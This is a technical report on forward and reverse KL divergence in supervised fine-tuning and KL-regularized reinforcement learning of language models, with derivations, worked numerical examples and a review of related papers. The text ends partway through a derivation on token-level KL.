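# Forward and reverse KL divergence in supervised and reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

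## What are forward and reverse KL divergence?

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order of the two distributions, so any pair has a forward and a reverse KL divergence. The distinction comes from statistics, and it entered the study of large language models because two standard ways of training them each minimize a different one. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, minimizes a forward KL divergence. Reinforcement learning that rewards a model for high scores and penalizes it for moving away from the original model minimizes a reverse one. Researchers often use this difference to explain why models trained in the two ways behave differently.

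### Language models and how fine-tuning changes them

A language model reads a prompt and writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far, and a random draw from those probabilities gives the next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the steps. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 as its first token and then gives a full stop 0.8, it writes the response "Paris." with probability 0.72. For a prompt x and a response y of T tokens,

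π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

For each prompt, a language model is a probability distribution over responses. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a distribution a policy, and the policy here is always the language model being trained.

Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text and then fine-tune it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect prompts x and desired responses y, written by people or by another model, and adjust the model, or policy π, to raise the log-likelihood of those responses. The loss is the average of −log π(y | x) over the dataset, and the policy generates no responses during this training.

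Reinforcement learning (RL) uses a reward r(x, y), a number that rates a response y to a prompt x, and needs no example responses. The reward may come from a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict human preferences. It may also be a verifiable reward, which comes from a program that checks the answer and returns 1 or 0. The policy generates several responses, each is scored, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

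A policy that chases reward alone can drift a long way from the competent model it started as. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and readable mathematics with wildly wrong answers among the symptoms. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty, so that training maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π || π_ref),

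where the average runs over responses that the policy writes. The reference policy π_ref is a fixed model, usually the checkpoint from which training started, and a larger β holds the policy closer to it. Some recent recipes do without the penalty. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture that accompanies the book, names the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as examples, and notes that the exact link between RL and reverse KL holds only when the penalty is present.

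### The definition and its two directions

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)].

Each outcome contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under P to its probability under Q, weighted by its probability under P. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The total is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The asymmetry comes mainly from the weights. Outcomes that are common under P count heavily and outcomes that never occur under P do not count, so exchanging P and Q changes which outcomes matter.

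In fine-tuning, one of the two distributions is the policy and the other is the target, meaning the distribution that training would reach with perfect optimization and an unrestricted model. Forward KL is KL(target || policy), an average over samples from the target. Reverse KL is KL(policy || target), an average over samples from the policy. Graduate Descent's blog post *KL-Divergence as an Objective Function* gives a mnemonic for the order: "When the truth comes first, you get the whole truth". For SFT, the target is the distribution the example responses came from. For RL with the KL penalty, it is the reward-tilted policy, the reference policy reweighted toward responses with high reward.

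The sum over all responses is too large to compute directly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different responses of 100 tokens. Training therefore uses samples, and the two directions need samples from different places. Forward KL needs only samples from the target, which in SFT are the demonstrations in the dataset. Reverse KL needs responses sampled from the policy and the target's probability for each one. Graduate Descent points out that, for optimization, this probability only has to be correct up to a constant factor, which is convenient when the target is easy to score but hard to sample from.

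The direction of the divergence and the source of the samples are nevertheless separate choices. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) separates them for distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. Either model can generate the response, and the trainer can then use either forward or reverse KL to compare the two models' probabilities at each token. The choices are linked when the divergence is between whole responses, because forward KL averages over the teacher's responses and reverse KL over the student's. An experiment that changes both the direction and the source at once cannot separate their effects.

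The names for the two directions vary between sources. Minka's *Divergence measures and message passing* (2005) calls forward KL "inclusive" and reverse KL "exclusive". It also describes reverse KL as zero-forcing, because a zero in the target forces a zero in the fit. Slides from LMU Munich's course Introduction to Machine Learning label reverse KL "zero-avoiding", which sounds like the opposite.

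More confusingly, authors also use "forward" and "reverse" for other pairs of distributions. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses them for the penalty: forward KL is KL(reference || policy) and reverse KL is KL(policy || reference). *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) also uses them for the gap between the policy being updated and the version of it that generated the samples. None of these is a divergence from the target. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) showed that reversing the penalty changes the target itself, and that intuitions about fitting a given target need not carry over. In this report, unqualified "forward KL" and "reverse KL" compare the policy with its target, while a forward-KL or reverse-KL penalty compares it with the reference policy.

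### Three possible responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. A and C are good answers, and B is garbled. The target gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. The policy is too limited to match the target and can take only one of two distributions. Candidate 1 is uniform, with one third on each response. Candidate 2 is (0.96, 0.02, 0.02), so it almost always produces A. The table below shows each response's contribution to each divergence, in nats. The small discrepancy in the last row is due to rounding.

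| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, candidate 1 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Forward KL, candidate 2 | −0.33 | 0.00 | 1.57 | 1.24 |
| Reverse KL, candidate 1 | −0.13 | 0.94 | −0.13 | 0.68 |
| Reverse KL, candidate 2 | 0.65 | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.58 |

Candidate 1, the uniform policy, fits the target much better under forward KL, while candidate 2 fits much better under reverse KL. Candidate 2 has a poor forward KL score because it gives response C a probability of only 0.02, while the target gives it 0.49. Forward KL weights this mismatch by the target's probability, but reverse KL weights it by the policy's, so the mismatch has little effect on reverse KL. Candidate 1 produces the garbled response a third of the time. Reverse KL gives that error a weight of one third, while forward KL gives it a weight of 0.02.

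A mode is a peak of a distribution, in this case A or C. Any single response of realistic length has a tiny probability, so for language models the word usually refers loosely to a cluster of similar responses, such as one method of solving a mathematics problem. Forward KL is called mode-covering, or mass-covering, because an imperfect fit tends to spread over all the target's peaks, even if this puts some probability on the low-probability regions between them. Reverse KL is called mode-seeking because an imperfect fit tends to concentrate on some of the peaks and omit the others.

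These are tendencies, and one of them fails if the example changes slightly. If the target were (0.475, 0.05, 0.475), with slightly more probability on B, the uniform candidate would have the lower reverse KL as well, at 0.40 nats against 0.59. If the policy could represent any distribution, minimizing either divergence would make it match the target, where both divergences are zero.

Forward and reverse KL differ most when a probability reaches zero. Suppose candidate 2 gives C no probability and becomes (0.98, 0.02, 0). Its forward KL is now infinite, because the sum includes the ratio 0.49/0 with a weight of 0.49. Its reverse KL is only 0.68, because the term for C has a weight of zero. Reverse KL still penalizes dropping C, since probabilities must sum to one and the probability taken from C makes the policy exceed the target elsewhere. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators,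 therefore slightly overstates the case when it concludes that under reverse KL a policy can collapse to a single mode "without penalty". If a policy covers only outcomes that hold a share m of the target's probability, its reverse KL is at least −log m, which is about 0.69 nats for dropping half the target and 4.6 for dropping 99 percent of it.

If the zero is in the target instead, as in (0.5, 0, 0.5), the uniform candidate has an infinite reverse KL because it sometimes writes a response that the target never produces. Its forward KL is only 0.41. Minka writes that forward (inclusive) KL avoids false negatives, while reverse (exclusive) KL avoids false positives. Language models normally compute probabilities with a softmax, which never returns exactly zero, so in practice these divergences are very large rather than infinite.

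The same pattern appears when an optimizer searches a whole family of distributions instead of choosing between two candidates. In the usual textbook example, a single bell curve is fitted to a target with two humps. The forward fit stretches across both humps, and the reverse fit covers only one. Minka also works through a discrete case in which two binary variables always agree, with both 0 with probability 1/4 and both 1 with probability 3/4. The approximation has to treat the variables as independent, so it cannot represent the dependence between them. The forward fit gets each variable's own probabilities right but puts 3/8 of its probability on mismatched pairs, which never occur in the target. The reverse fit avoids mismatched pairs by keeping only the case in which both are 1. The reverse problem also has a second, worse local solution where both are 0, and an optimizer that starts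 in the wrong place may stay there. Minka does not declare either fit better; the choice depends on which properties of the target one wants to keep.

### The popular account

This example can also explain how fine-tuned language models behave. SFT minimizes forward KL, so an SFT model should look like candidate 1. It should cover everything in the demonstrations and stay diverse, but give too much probability to poor responses. RL minimizes reverse KL, so an RL model should be precise and narrow, like candidate 2.

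*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) warns that forward KL can leave a student model of limited capacity "overly diffuse". *Beyond RLHF* (2025) says that reverse KL's mode-seeking behavior tends to yield realistic output, and cites a preference for it in image generation. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) adds that mode-seeking can suit a developer who wants to imitate some aspects of the demonstrations and discard others.

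The most common criticism of reverse KL is that it narrows the range of a model's outputs. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) links reverse KL to the tendency of RL-trained policies to settle on a single solution. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also links it to declines in pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Pass@k often falls after RL with verifiable rewards, even though accuracy on a single attempt improves.

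In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) call the account "conventional wisdom". They derive from it the prediction that SFT should forget less than RL, because a method that covers every mode ought to preserve a model's old skills. In their experiments on language models, SFT forgot more than RL. GX-Chen and colleagues also treat the account as a common belief, and dispute that it applies to RL with a KL penalty.

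It is hard to attribute differences between SFT and RL models to the direction of the KL divergence, partly because the two methods also differ in their targets and in the source of their training responses. A set of demonstrations and a reward-tilted policy may have quite different peaks, and a narrow model could be a faithful copy of a narrow target. The training responses usually come from a person or another model in SFT, but from the policy itself in RL. Either difference could produce a model that is diverse and sloppy or one that is precise and narrow, regardless of the direction of the KL divergence.

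## In what exact sense is SFT forward KL and RL reverse KL?

The SFT objective equals a forward KL divergence and the RL objective equals a reverse KL divergence, each up to a fixed factor and a constant that does not depend on the policy. The SFT identity holds for any source of demonstrations. The RL identity requires the KL penalty, and its target distribution usually differs from the one SFT targets.

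Both derivations use the same small example, with new numbers for the responses A, B and C. A and B are correct and get a reward of 1, while C is wrong and gets 0. The reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and β is 0.5. The formulas are for a single prompt x; a real objective averages them over prompts.

### The SFT loss

Let p_data(y | x) be the distribution that the demonstrations come from. The expected SFT loss is the average of −log π(y | x) over that distribution. Adding and subtracting log p_data(y | x) splits it into two parts:

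E_data[−log π(y | x)]

= E_data[−log p_data(y | x)] + E_data[log p_data(y | x) − log π(y | x)]

= H(p_data) + KL(p_data || π).

The entropy H(p_data) measures how varied the demonstrations are. It does not depend on the policy, so lowering the loss lowers the forward KL by the same amount.

Suppose the people who write the demonstrations make mistakes, and produce A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The reference policy's expected loss on their answers is 1.077 nats, of which 1.030 is entropy and 0.047 is forward KL. Training can remove only the forward KL, and it does so by raising the probability of the wrong answer, C, from 0.1 to 0.2, the rate at which the writers give it.

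The target distribution can be defined in two ways. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, takes it to be the unknown distribution that produced the dataset, which the examples only approximate. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, take it to be the distribution of the dataset itself. The difference matters when each prompt has only one demonstration, as is common. The dataset distribution then gives that response a probability of 1 and has zero entropy for the prompt, so a model that minimized the KL perfectly would reproduce the demonstrations word for word. Matching the variety of human answers through SFT therefore depends on the model generalizing across prompts.

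The identity also holds token by token. Because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, the forward KL between whole responses is a sum of forward KLs between next-token distributions. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) derives this equivalence by treating each token as an action in a sequence of decisions. Every term in the sum is conditioned on a prefix from the demonstrations, so SFT does not train the model to continue from its own mistakes, and small errors can compound when it generates text.

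### The RL objective

The derivation for RL starts from the penalized reward and writes out the KL term as an average over the policy's responses:

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π || π_ref)

= E_π[r(x, y) − β log π(y | x) + β log π_ref(y | x)]

= −β E_π[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) − r(x, y)/β]

= −β E_π[log π(y | x) − log(π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))].

The last line looks almost like a KL divergence. The obstacle is that the product π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), fixes this:

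Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

π_tilt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The distribution π_tilt is the reward-tilted policy. Substituting Z(x) π_tilt(y | x) for the product gives

J(π) = −β E_π[log π(y | x) − log π_tilt(y | x) − log Z(x)]

= −β KL(π || π_tilt) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) depends on the reference policy, the reward and β, but not on the policy being trained, so maximizing J is the same as minimizing the reverse KL to the reward-tilted policy. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues proved this in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022). They note that Ziegler and colleagues had mentioned the optimal policy in 2019 without deriving it.

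In the example, exp(1/0.5) is about 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities of A and B by 7.39, and that of C by 1, gives 4.43, 2.22 and 0.10. Their sum, Z, is 6.75, and dividing each product by Z gives a target of about (0.657, 0.328, 0.015). The table below compares this target with three other policies.

| Policy (A, B, C) | Mean reward | KL to reference | Objective J | KL to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
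| Reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.110 |
| Always A (1, 0, 0) | 1.000 | 0.511 | 0.745 | 0.420 |
| Never C (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 1.000 | 0.105 | 0.947 | 0.015 |
| Target (0.657, 0.328, 0.015) | 0.985 | 0.061 | 0.955 | 0.000 |

In every row, J equals 0.955 minus half the value in the last column, up to rounding. The 0.955 is β log Z, the highest J any policy can reach. The target has a slightly lower reward than the policy that never writes C, because removing the last 1.5 percent of wrong answers would increase the penalty by more than it increases the reward.

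Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses. When β is very large, β log Z is close to the reference policy's mean reward, because the optimal policy stays close to the reference. As β approaches zero, β log Z approaches the highest reward among the responses the reference can produce. Training never needs the value of Z, because Z doesn't depend on the policy being trained.

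The table also shows the penalty separately from the divergence to the target. An unchanged policy has zero penalty, but its divergence to the target is still 0.110 nats.

Tilting preserves the ratio between responses with equal rewards, so A remains twice as likely as B, while the ratio of A to C rises from 6 to 44. A response that the reference policy never produces keeps probability zero, whatever its reward. Fan's result requires that β be positive, that rewards have an upper bound, and that the reference give positive probability to everything the policy can write. Fan also derives the optimum by setting the derivative of the objective to zero under the constraint that probabilities sum to one, and shows that the optimum is unique. The KL identity holds for every policy, not just the optimum. So even if a model cannot represent the target, a higher J still means a lower reverse KL among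 the policies it can represent.

An ordinary policy gradient, which raises the log-probability of responses in proportion to their reward, can optimize this objective if β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] is subtracted from each response's reward. The modified reward depends on the policy, which would normally add another term to the gradient, but Korbak and colleagues show that this term averages to zero. Fan cautions, however, that popular RL algorithms optimize approximations of J. For example, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples a group of responses to each prompt and divides their rewards by the group's standard deviation, so the balance between reward and penalty varies from prompt to prompt. The way the code estimates the penalty can introduce a further discrepancy.

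### The tilted policy as a Bayesian posterior

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a distribution over hypotheses before seeing the evidence. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then renormalizes to get a posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out that the reward-tilted policy is a posterior of exactly this form, with the reference policy as the prior over responses and exp(r/β) in place of the probability of the evidence.

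They interpret the evidence as an event that happens with probability exp(r) when the model writes a response with reward r. This requires rewards of zero or below. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the posterior is the reference model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive.

The running example fits this picture after subtracting 1 from every reward, which leaves the target unchanged. A judge who accepts every A and B, but accepts C with probability exp(−1/0.5), or 13.5 percent, would accept 91.4 percent of the reference policy's responses. The accepted responses would follow the tilted distribution, and the acceptance rate, 0.914, is the value of Z for the shifted rewards.

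On this reading, KL-regularized RL is a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a restricted family of distributions for the one with the lowest reverse KL. When β = 1, J is a lower bound on log Z, and the gap is the reverse KL. The idea comes from control as inference, which treats choosing actions as inferring which actions are likely given a good outcome. The penalty has a related history in KL control, which Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues trace to Todorov (2007) and Kappen and colleagues (2012). Jaques and colleagues applied the penalty to sequence models in 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues later used it to train language models on human preferences.

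The reward, β and the reference policy determine the target distribution. The direction of the divergence affects only how an imperfect model approximates that target. A bad result could come from the choice of target or from the approximation, and evidence about one is not evidence about the other.

The word "evidence" needs care, because a preference score or a correctness check is not usually the log-probability of any event. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues remark that β has no clear meaning as part of a target. Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede that their view gives little guidance on how to set β. They also mention that during one group's RL training, reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the starting model, which their view does not explain.

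### When SFT and RL have the same target

SFT and RL have the same target only if the demonstrations come from the reward-tilted policy, even though the two identities look symmetric. In the example, the human writers produce C with probability 0.2, and the tilted policy produces it with probability 0.015. Perfect SFT therefore doubles the model's rate of wrong answers, while perfect RL cuts it to about a seventh. The direction of the divergence doesn't cause this difference, because both methods reach their targets exactly.

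The SFT target does not depend on the starting checkpoint, although the checkpoint affects how quickly and how well a real model fits that target. Demonstrations can therefore teach a response that the model would never have written. In KL-regularized RL, the starting checkpoint is the reference policy, which is a factor in the target, so any response with zero probability under the checkpoint also has zero probability in the target.

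SFT can have the same target if we train on the reference policy's own responses and weight each by exp(r/β). Fan shows that this minimizes the forward KL to the reward-tilted policy. Keeping only high-reward samples is a related method.

Another method fits an explicitly chosen target by forward KL using samples from the policy itself. Distributional Policy Gradients (DPG), which Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues compare with RL, starts from an unnormalized score P(y) for every response, with sum Z. Its gradient for the forward KL is

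−(1/Z) E_π[(P(y)/π(y)) ∇ log π(y)].

The factor P(y)/π(y) corrects for drawing responses from the policy instead of the target. Each update looks like RL with P(y)/π(y) as the reward, but the average of this reward is Σ π(y) P(y)/π(y) = Z for every policy that covers the target, so there is nothing to maximize. The resemblance is still useful because it suggests a standard RL technique for reducing noise, which is to subtract a baseline from the reward. In experiments on controlling the topic, sentiment and gender balance of generated text, using Z as the baseline improved stability and sample efficiency.

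DPG trains on the policy's own responses but minimizes forward KL. This makes it an exception to a rule of thumb in Lambert's lecture that the source of the samples determines the direction of the KL.

The opposite exchange, a reverse KL to human demonstrations, is harder because it requires the probability that the demonstrators would have written each of the policy's responses, which a dataset does not contain. Sun's solution is to train a discriminator, a second model that learns to tell demonstrations from the policy's responses. If D is the discriminator's estimated probability that a response is a demonstration, then log[D/(1 − D)] equals log[p_data/π] for a perfect discriminator, and log[D/(1 − D)] can be used as the reward for training the policy.

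SFT is therefore usually paired with forward KL, and RL with reverse KL, largely for convenience. Demonstrations are samples from the target distribution, and forward KL can be minimized from these without knowing their probabilities. A reward and a reference policy instead give the target's probabilities up to the factor Z, which is enough to minimize reverse KL using samples from the model being trained.

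### RL without the penalty

If β is zero, the derivation fails because it divides by β. The objective is then only the expected reward, so every distribution over the highest-reward responses is optimal. In the example, always writing A, always writing B and any mixture of the two all have an expected reward of 1.

Taking the limit as β shrinks toward zero does not restore the identity. The tilted policy approaches (2/3, 1/3, 0), the reference policy restricted to correct responses. This distribution gives C zero probability, but a softmax policy always gives C some, so the reverse KL to it is infinite for every policy the model can represent and cannot be used to rank them.

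When several optima are equally good, the starting point and the optimizer determine which one training approaches. Suppose the example policy has one adjustable score per response and training follows the exact gradient of expected reward in very small steps. A and B earn the same reward, but A's score rises faster because A is already more probable. By the time C's probability has fallen to 1 percent, the ratio of A's probability to B's has grown from 2 to about 4. With the penalty, the ratio at the optimum is still 2.

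Korbak, Perez and Buckley call the loss of variety under pure reward maximization "distribution collapse". They argue that better exploration or a more accurate reward would not prevent it, because the objective always favors moving probability away from responses that are even slightly worse than the best. They cite losses of fluency or diversity in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. They also argue that a full distribution helps even a user who wants one translation and may care only about the best output, because it shows the model's uncertainty and supports methods that combine several sampled answers.

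They conclude that KL-regularized RL succeeds because it minimizes a divergence. They argue that RL without a KL term degenerates, while methods that minimize a KL divergence without RL work well. Several models from 2026 weaken the claim that RL degenerates without a KL term, at least for reasoning and for agents that use tools.

*GLM-5* (2026) describes an RL stage for mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools, with rewards of 1 or 0. Its developers removed the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement" and reported stable gains in all four domains. The β of 2 in their loss formula bounds the mismatch between the probabilities that the training software and the text-generation software assign to the same token, and is unrelated to the KL penalty. A reverse KL returns at the end of the pipeline, where GLM-5 learns from its own earlier checkpoints. Each sampled token receives the log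 of an earlier checkpoint's probability divided by the current model's, which is a one-sample estimate of the negative reverse KL to that checkpoint.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model trained with RL on general, agentic and coding tasks. According to Lambert, the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy.

Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, also set the KL coefficient to zero when training agents to work in a computer terminal. Their 9-billion-parameter model improved from 49.4 to 65.6 percent on Terminal-Bench Lite, but runs often collapsed after 300 steps. Lambert, a co-author, says in the lecture that the team tried a small KL penalty, which made the collapse less severe but lowered the reward. He gives no figures for this trade-off. The published remedies were higher numerical precision in the model's output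 layer, 32 responses per prompt instead of 8, and more reliable infrastructure for running the tasks.

These successes do not refute the claim about the optimum, because training stops long before the model reaches it. A model that solves two thirds of its test tasks is still far from putting all its probability on maximal-reward responses. Removing the KL penalty also does not make the policy drift without limit. Lambert shows a run on OLMo-2-7B, an open model, with β set to zero, in which the reward climbed over about a million episodes while the KL to the reference rose and then fluctuated.

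Many of these recipes instead limit how far the policy moves from the version that generated its training responses. *Tmax* uses DPPO (Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization), which ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote them. Lambert attributes the shift to the long interactions of tool-using agents, where the gap between the policy and its sampler is a bigger problem than distance from the starting model. In the *Tmax* experiments, instability increased beyond ten turns and was absent below five.

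A training method without a fixed reference can still contain a reverse KL. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study algorithms that repeatedly reset the reference to the latest policy in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, and show that the methods behind the 2025 Kimi models do this implicitly. If every round reached its target exactly, n rounds would multiply the original reference by exp(nr/β), so the final policy would be the target of a single KL-regularized problem with coefficient β/n. In the running example, two rounds at β = 0.5 give the same result as one at β = 0.25, and the probability of C falls to 0.002.

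Huang and colleagues prefer many small rounds for a practical reason. They construct a problem in which the starting model needs at most six attempts on average to produce a best response. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, first makes that response exponentially rare, even though the gradients are exact and the average reward rises at every step. Progress then stalls for an exponentially long time. A KL penalty toward the starting model does not prevent this, because the penalty must be weak for the policy to come close to the maximum reward, and a weak penalty pulls back strongly only once the best response has almost no probability. Resetting the reference allows a stronger penalty in each round, which keeps the best response likely enough to be sampled while the policy moves toward it in stages.

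## When does the direction of the divergence change the trained model?

Both divergences are zero only when the policy matches the target, so either direction produces the same policy if the policy can represent the target and training optimizes it perfectly. The direction can change the result only if the policy cannot represent the target or starts far from it, or if training stops early or uses too few samples.

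### Restricted and flexible models

A textbook example fits a single Gaussian, or bell curve, to a target with two peaks. Here the target is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means of −3 and 3 and standard deviations of 1. The forward fit matches the target's overall mean and variance, so it centers on 0 with a standard deviation of 3.2. It places a quarter of its probability between −1 and 1, where the target has only 2 percent. The reverse fit sits almost exactly on one peak, with a reverse KL of about 0.69 nats, compared with 0.94 for the forward fit. The other peak gives an equally good fit, and *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) plots the two solutions for a similar target as separate local minima.

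A categorical model divides the line into bins and has one adjustable score per bin, so it can take any shape. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Gaussian and categorical models to match a target with two peaks. As textbooks describe, the Gaussian spread over both peaks under forward KL and settled on one under reverse KL. The categorical model recovered both peaks within 400 steps under either direction.

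Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024) obtained the same result with toy next-token distributions in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*. Students trained with either direction matched the teacher's distribution after 200 epochs, whatever its shape. Wu and colleagues conclude that mode-seeking and mode-covering do not occur when language models learn from a teacher, because the usual intuition depends on continuous distributions and a student with a single peak.

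The direction of the divergence can change the fitted model even when the variables are discrete. In Minka's example with two binary variables, the forward and reverse fits differ because the model must treat the variables as independent. Similarly, a language model may be able to produce any next-token distribution for one prompt but not the right one for every prompt at once.

Zucchet and Linderman built a toy model with this limitation. Each context has a fixed random embedding of 128 numbers, and one shared matrix turns every embedding into scores for 64 tokens. With few contexts, the student matches the teacher and ends with almost the same entropy under either divergence. With many contexts, the shared matrix cannot match the teacher on all of them, so forward KL leaves the student with more entropy than the teacher, and reverse KL usually leaves it with less.

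### Close to the target

Near the target, the two directions are almost the same function. Both belong to the family of f-divergences, which have the form Σ q_j f(p_j/q_j). Here p is the policy, q is the target, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Reverse KL uses f(t) = t log t, and forward KL uses f(t) = −log t. Write p_j = q_j + δ_j, where the small differences δ_j sum to zero. A Taylor expansion around 1 gives

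Σ q_j f(1 + δ_j/q_j) ≈ f′(1) Σ δ_j + ½ f″(1) Σ δ_j²/q_j.

The first term is zero, and f″(1) equals 1 for both KL directions, so both divergences are approximately ½ Σ δ_j²/q_j. Any other f-divergence whose f is smooth at 1 gives the same expression times a constant. For a target of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a policy of (0.52, 0.29, 0.19), forward KL is 0.000819 nats, reverse KL is 0.000818, and the approximation is 0.000817.

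The gradients also agree to first order. If the policy starts near a target it can represent and both runs use the same contexts, training follows practically the same path under either divergence. When the distributions are this close, rounding errors can matter more than the direction of the divergence. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the Adam optimizer amplified such errors until a student drifted away from an initially identical teacher.

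A small KL divergence does not guarantee that the approximation holds. Zucchet and Linderman point out that every ratio p_j/q_j must be close to 1, including those for rare tokens, which barely affect the average. Suppose the target is (0.5, 0.499, 0.001) and the policy is (0.5, 0.49999, 0.00001). Forward KL is only 0.0036 nats and reverse KL only 0.0009, but forward KL pushes the third response upward more than 20 times as strongly.

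### Far from the target

The reason lies in the gradients of the softmax, which turns a score z_j for each response into a probability p_j = exp(z_j)/Σ exp(z_i). Raising z_j changes the probabilities at the rate

∂p_i/∂z_j = p_i(1[i = j] − p_j),

where 1[i = j] is 1 when i and j are the same response and 0 otherwise. Applying the chain rule to each divergence gives

forward: ∂KL(q || p)/∂z_j = p_j − q_j,

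reverse: ∂KL(p || q)/∂z_j = p_j [log(p_j/q_j) − KL(p || q)].

Training moves each score against its gradient. The forward gradient is the difference between the policy's probability and the target's, so training strongly raises the score of a response that the target favors, even if it is rare under the policy. The reverse gradient has p_j, the response's probability under the policy, as a factor. As p_j approaches zero, the log ratio grows in size too slowly to offset this factor, so the gradient also goes to zero.

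The first example in this report had two good responses, A and C, and a garbled one, B. The table below uses the same target with a policy that almost never generates C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Starting policy | 0.2 | 0.7999 | 0.0001 |
| Forward KL gradient | −0.29 | 0.78 | −0.49 |
| Reverse KL gradient | −0.73 | 0.73 | −0.001 |

Both directions lower B's score, but forward KL raises C's score fastest, while reverse KL raises almost only A's. If training follows the reverse gradient in very small steps, the policy first settles near probabilities of 0.96 for A and 0.04 for B, and C drops to about half its starting probability. The policy can represent the target exactly and eventually reaches it, but for a long time it resembles a mode-seeking fit. C takes more than a hundred times as long to reach a probability of 0.25 as it does under forward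 KL.

Reverse KL has a plateau like this for every subset of responses. Suppose the policy matches the target's proportions within a subset and gives everything else zero probability. Inside the subset, log(p_j/q_j) equals the KL divergence, so the bracket is zero. Outside it, p_j is zero. The whole gradient is therefore zero. A softmax policy can't reach such a point exactly, but it can linger nearby. *SelecTKD* (2025) proves that reverse KL has only one minimum, because it is strictly convex in the policy's probabilities. Training ends at that minimum, but a short run may stop on a plateau first.

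Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, analyze single gradient steps because developers often stop training early to prevent overfitting. They show that reverse KL can favor a subset of good responses even when the policy could represent all of them. They also describe reverse KL as the more aggressive of the two, but this depends on the current and target probabilities. Take two responses with the same current probability p and target probabilities q₁ > q₂. For a given step size, reverse KL separates their log-probabilities by p log(q₁/q₂), and forward KL by q₁ − q₂. Reverse KL therefore separates them faster only if p exceeds (q₁ − q₂)/log(q₁/q₂), which lies between the two target probabilities.

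Reverse KL is therefore quick to suppress an overused response and slow to promote a rare one. This helps explain a result from Wu and colleagues that seems to contradict it. Early in their toy runs, forward KL first fitted the target's most likely tokens (its head), while reverse KL first fitted the tail. A token in the target's tail may be common under the policy, in which case reverse KL corrects it quickly. The reverse KL gradient vanishes for tokens that are rare under the policy.

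In KL-regularized RL, the policy starts as the reference policy, so log(p_j/q_j) = log Z − r_j/β. Substituting this into the reverse-KL gradient gives −p_j(r_j − r̄)/β, where r̄ is the policy's mean reward. Apart from the factor 1/β, this is the ordinary policy gradient, in which the update to a response is proportional to its probability and to the difference between its reward and the mean. The weak reverse-KL gradient on rare responses is therefore the same problem as RL's difficulty in learning from successes that the policy rarely samples.

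Sampling makes the problem worse because GRPO gets no reward signal from a group of responses that are all correct or all incorrect. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when the success probability p is small, a group of G responses contains both correct and incorrect responses with probability about Gp. At p = 0.0001 and G = 16, only about one group in 625 provides a signal.

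### Whole responses and single tokens

The gradients above apply to any softmax choice, whether the options are whole responses or single tokens. The direction fixes who generates the text only when the divergence is between whole responses, and the chain rule shows why. For distributions a and b over whole responses,

KL(a || b) = E_a[Σ_t KL(a(· | x, y_<t) || b(· | x, y_<t))],

where y_<t is the text before token t. The average runs over text written by the first distribution, a.

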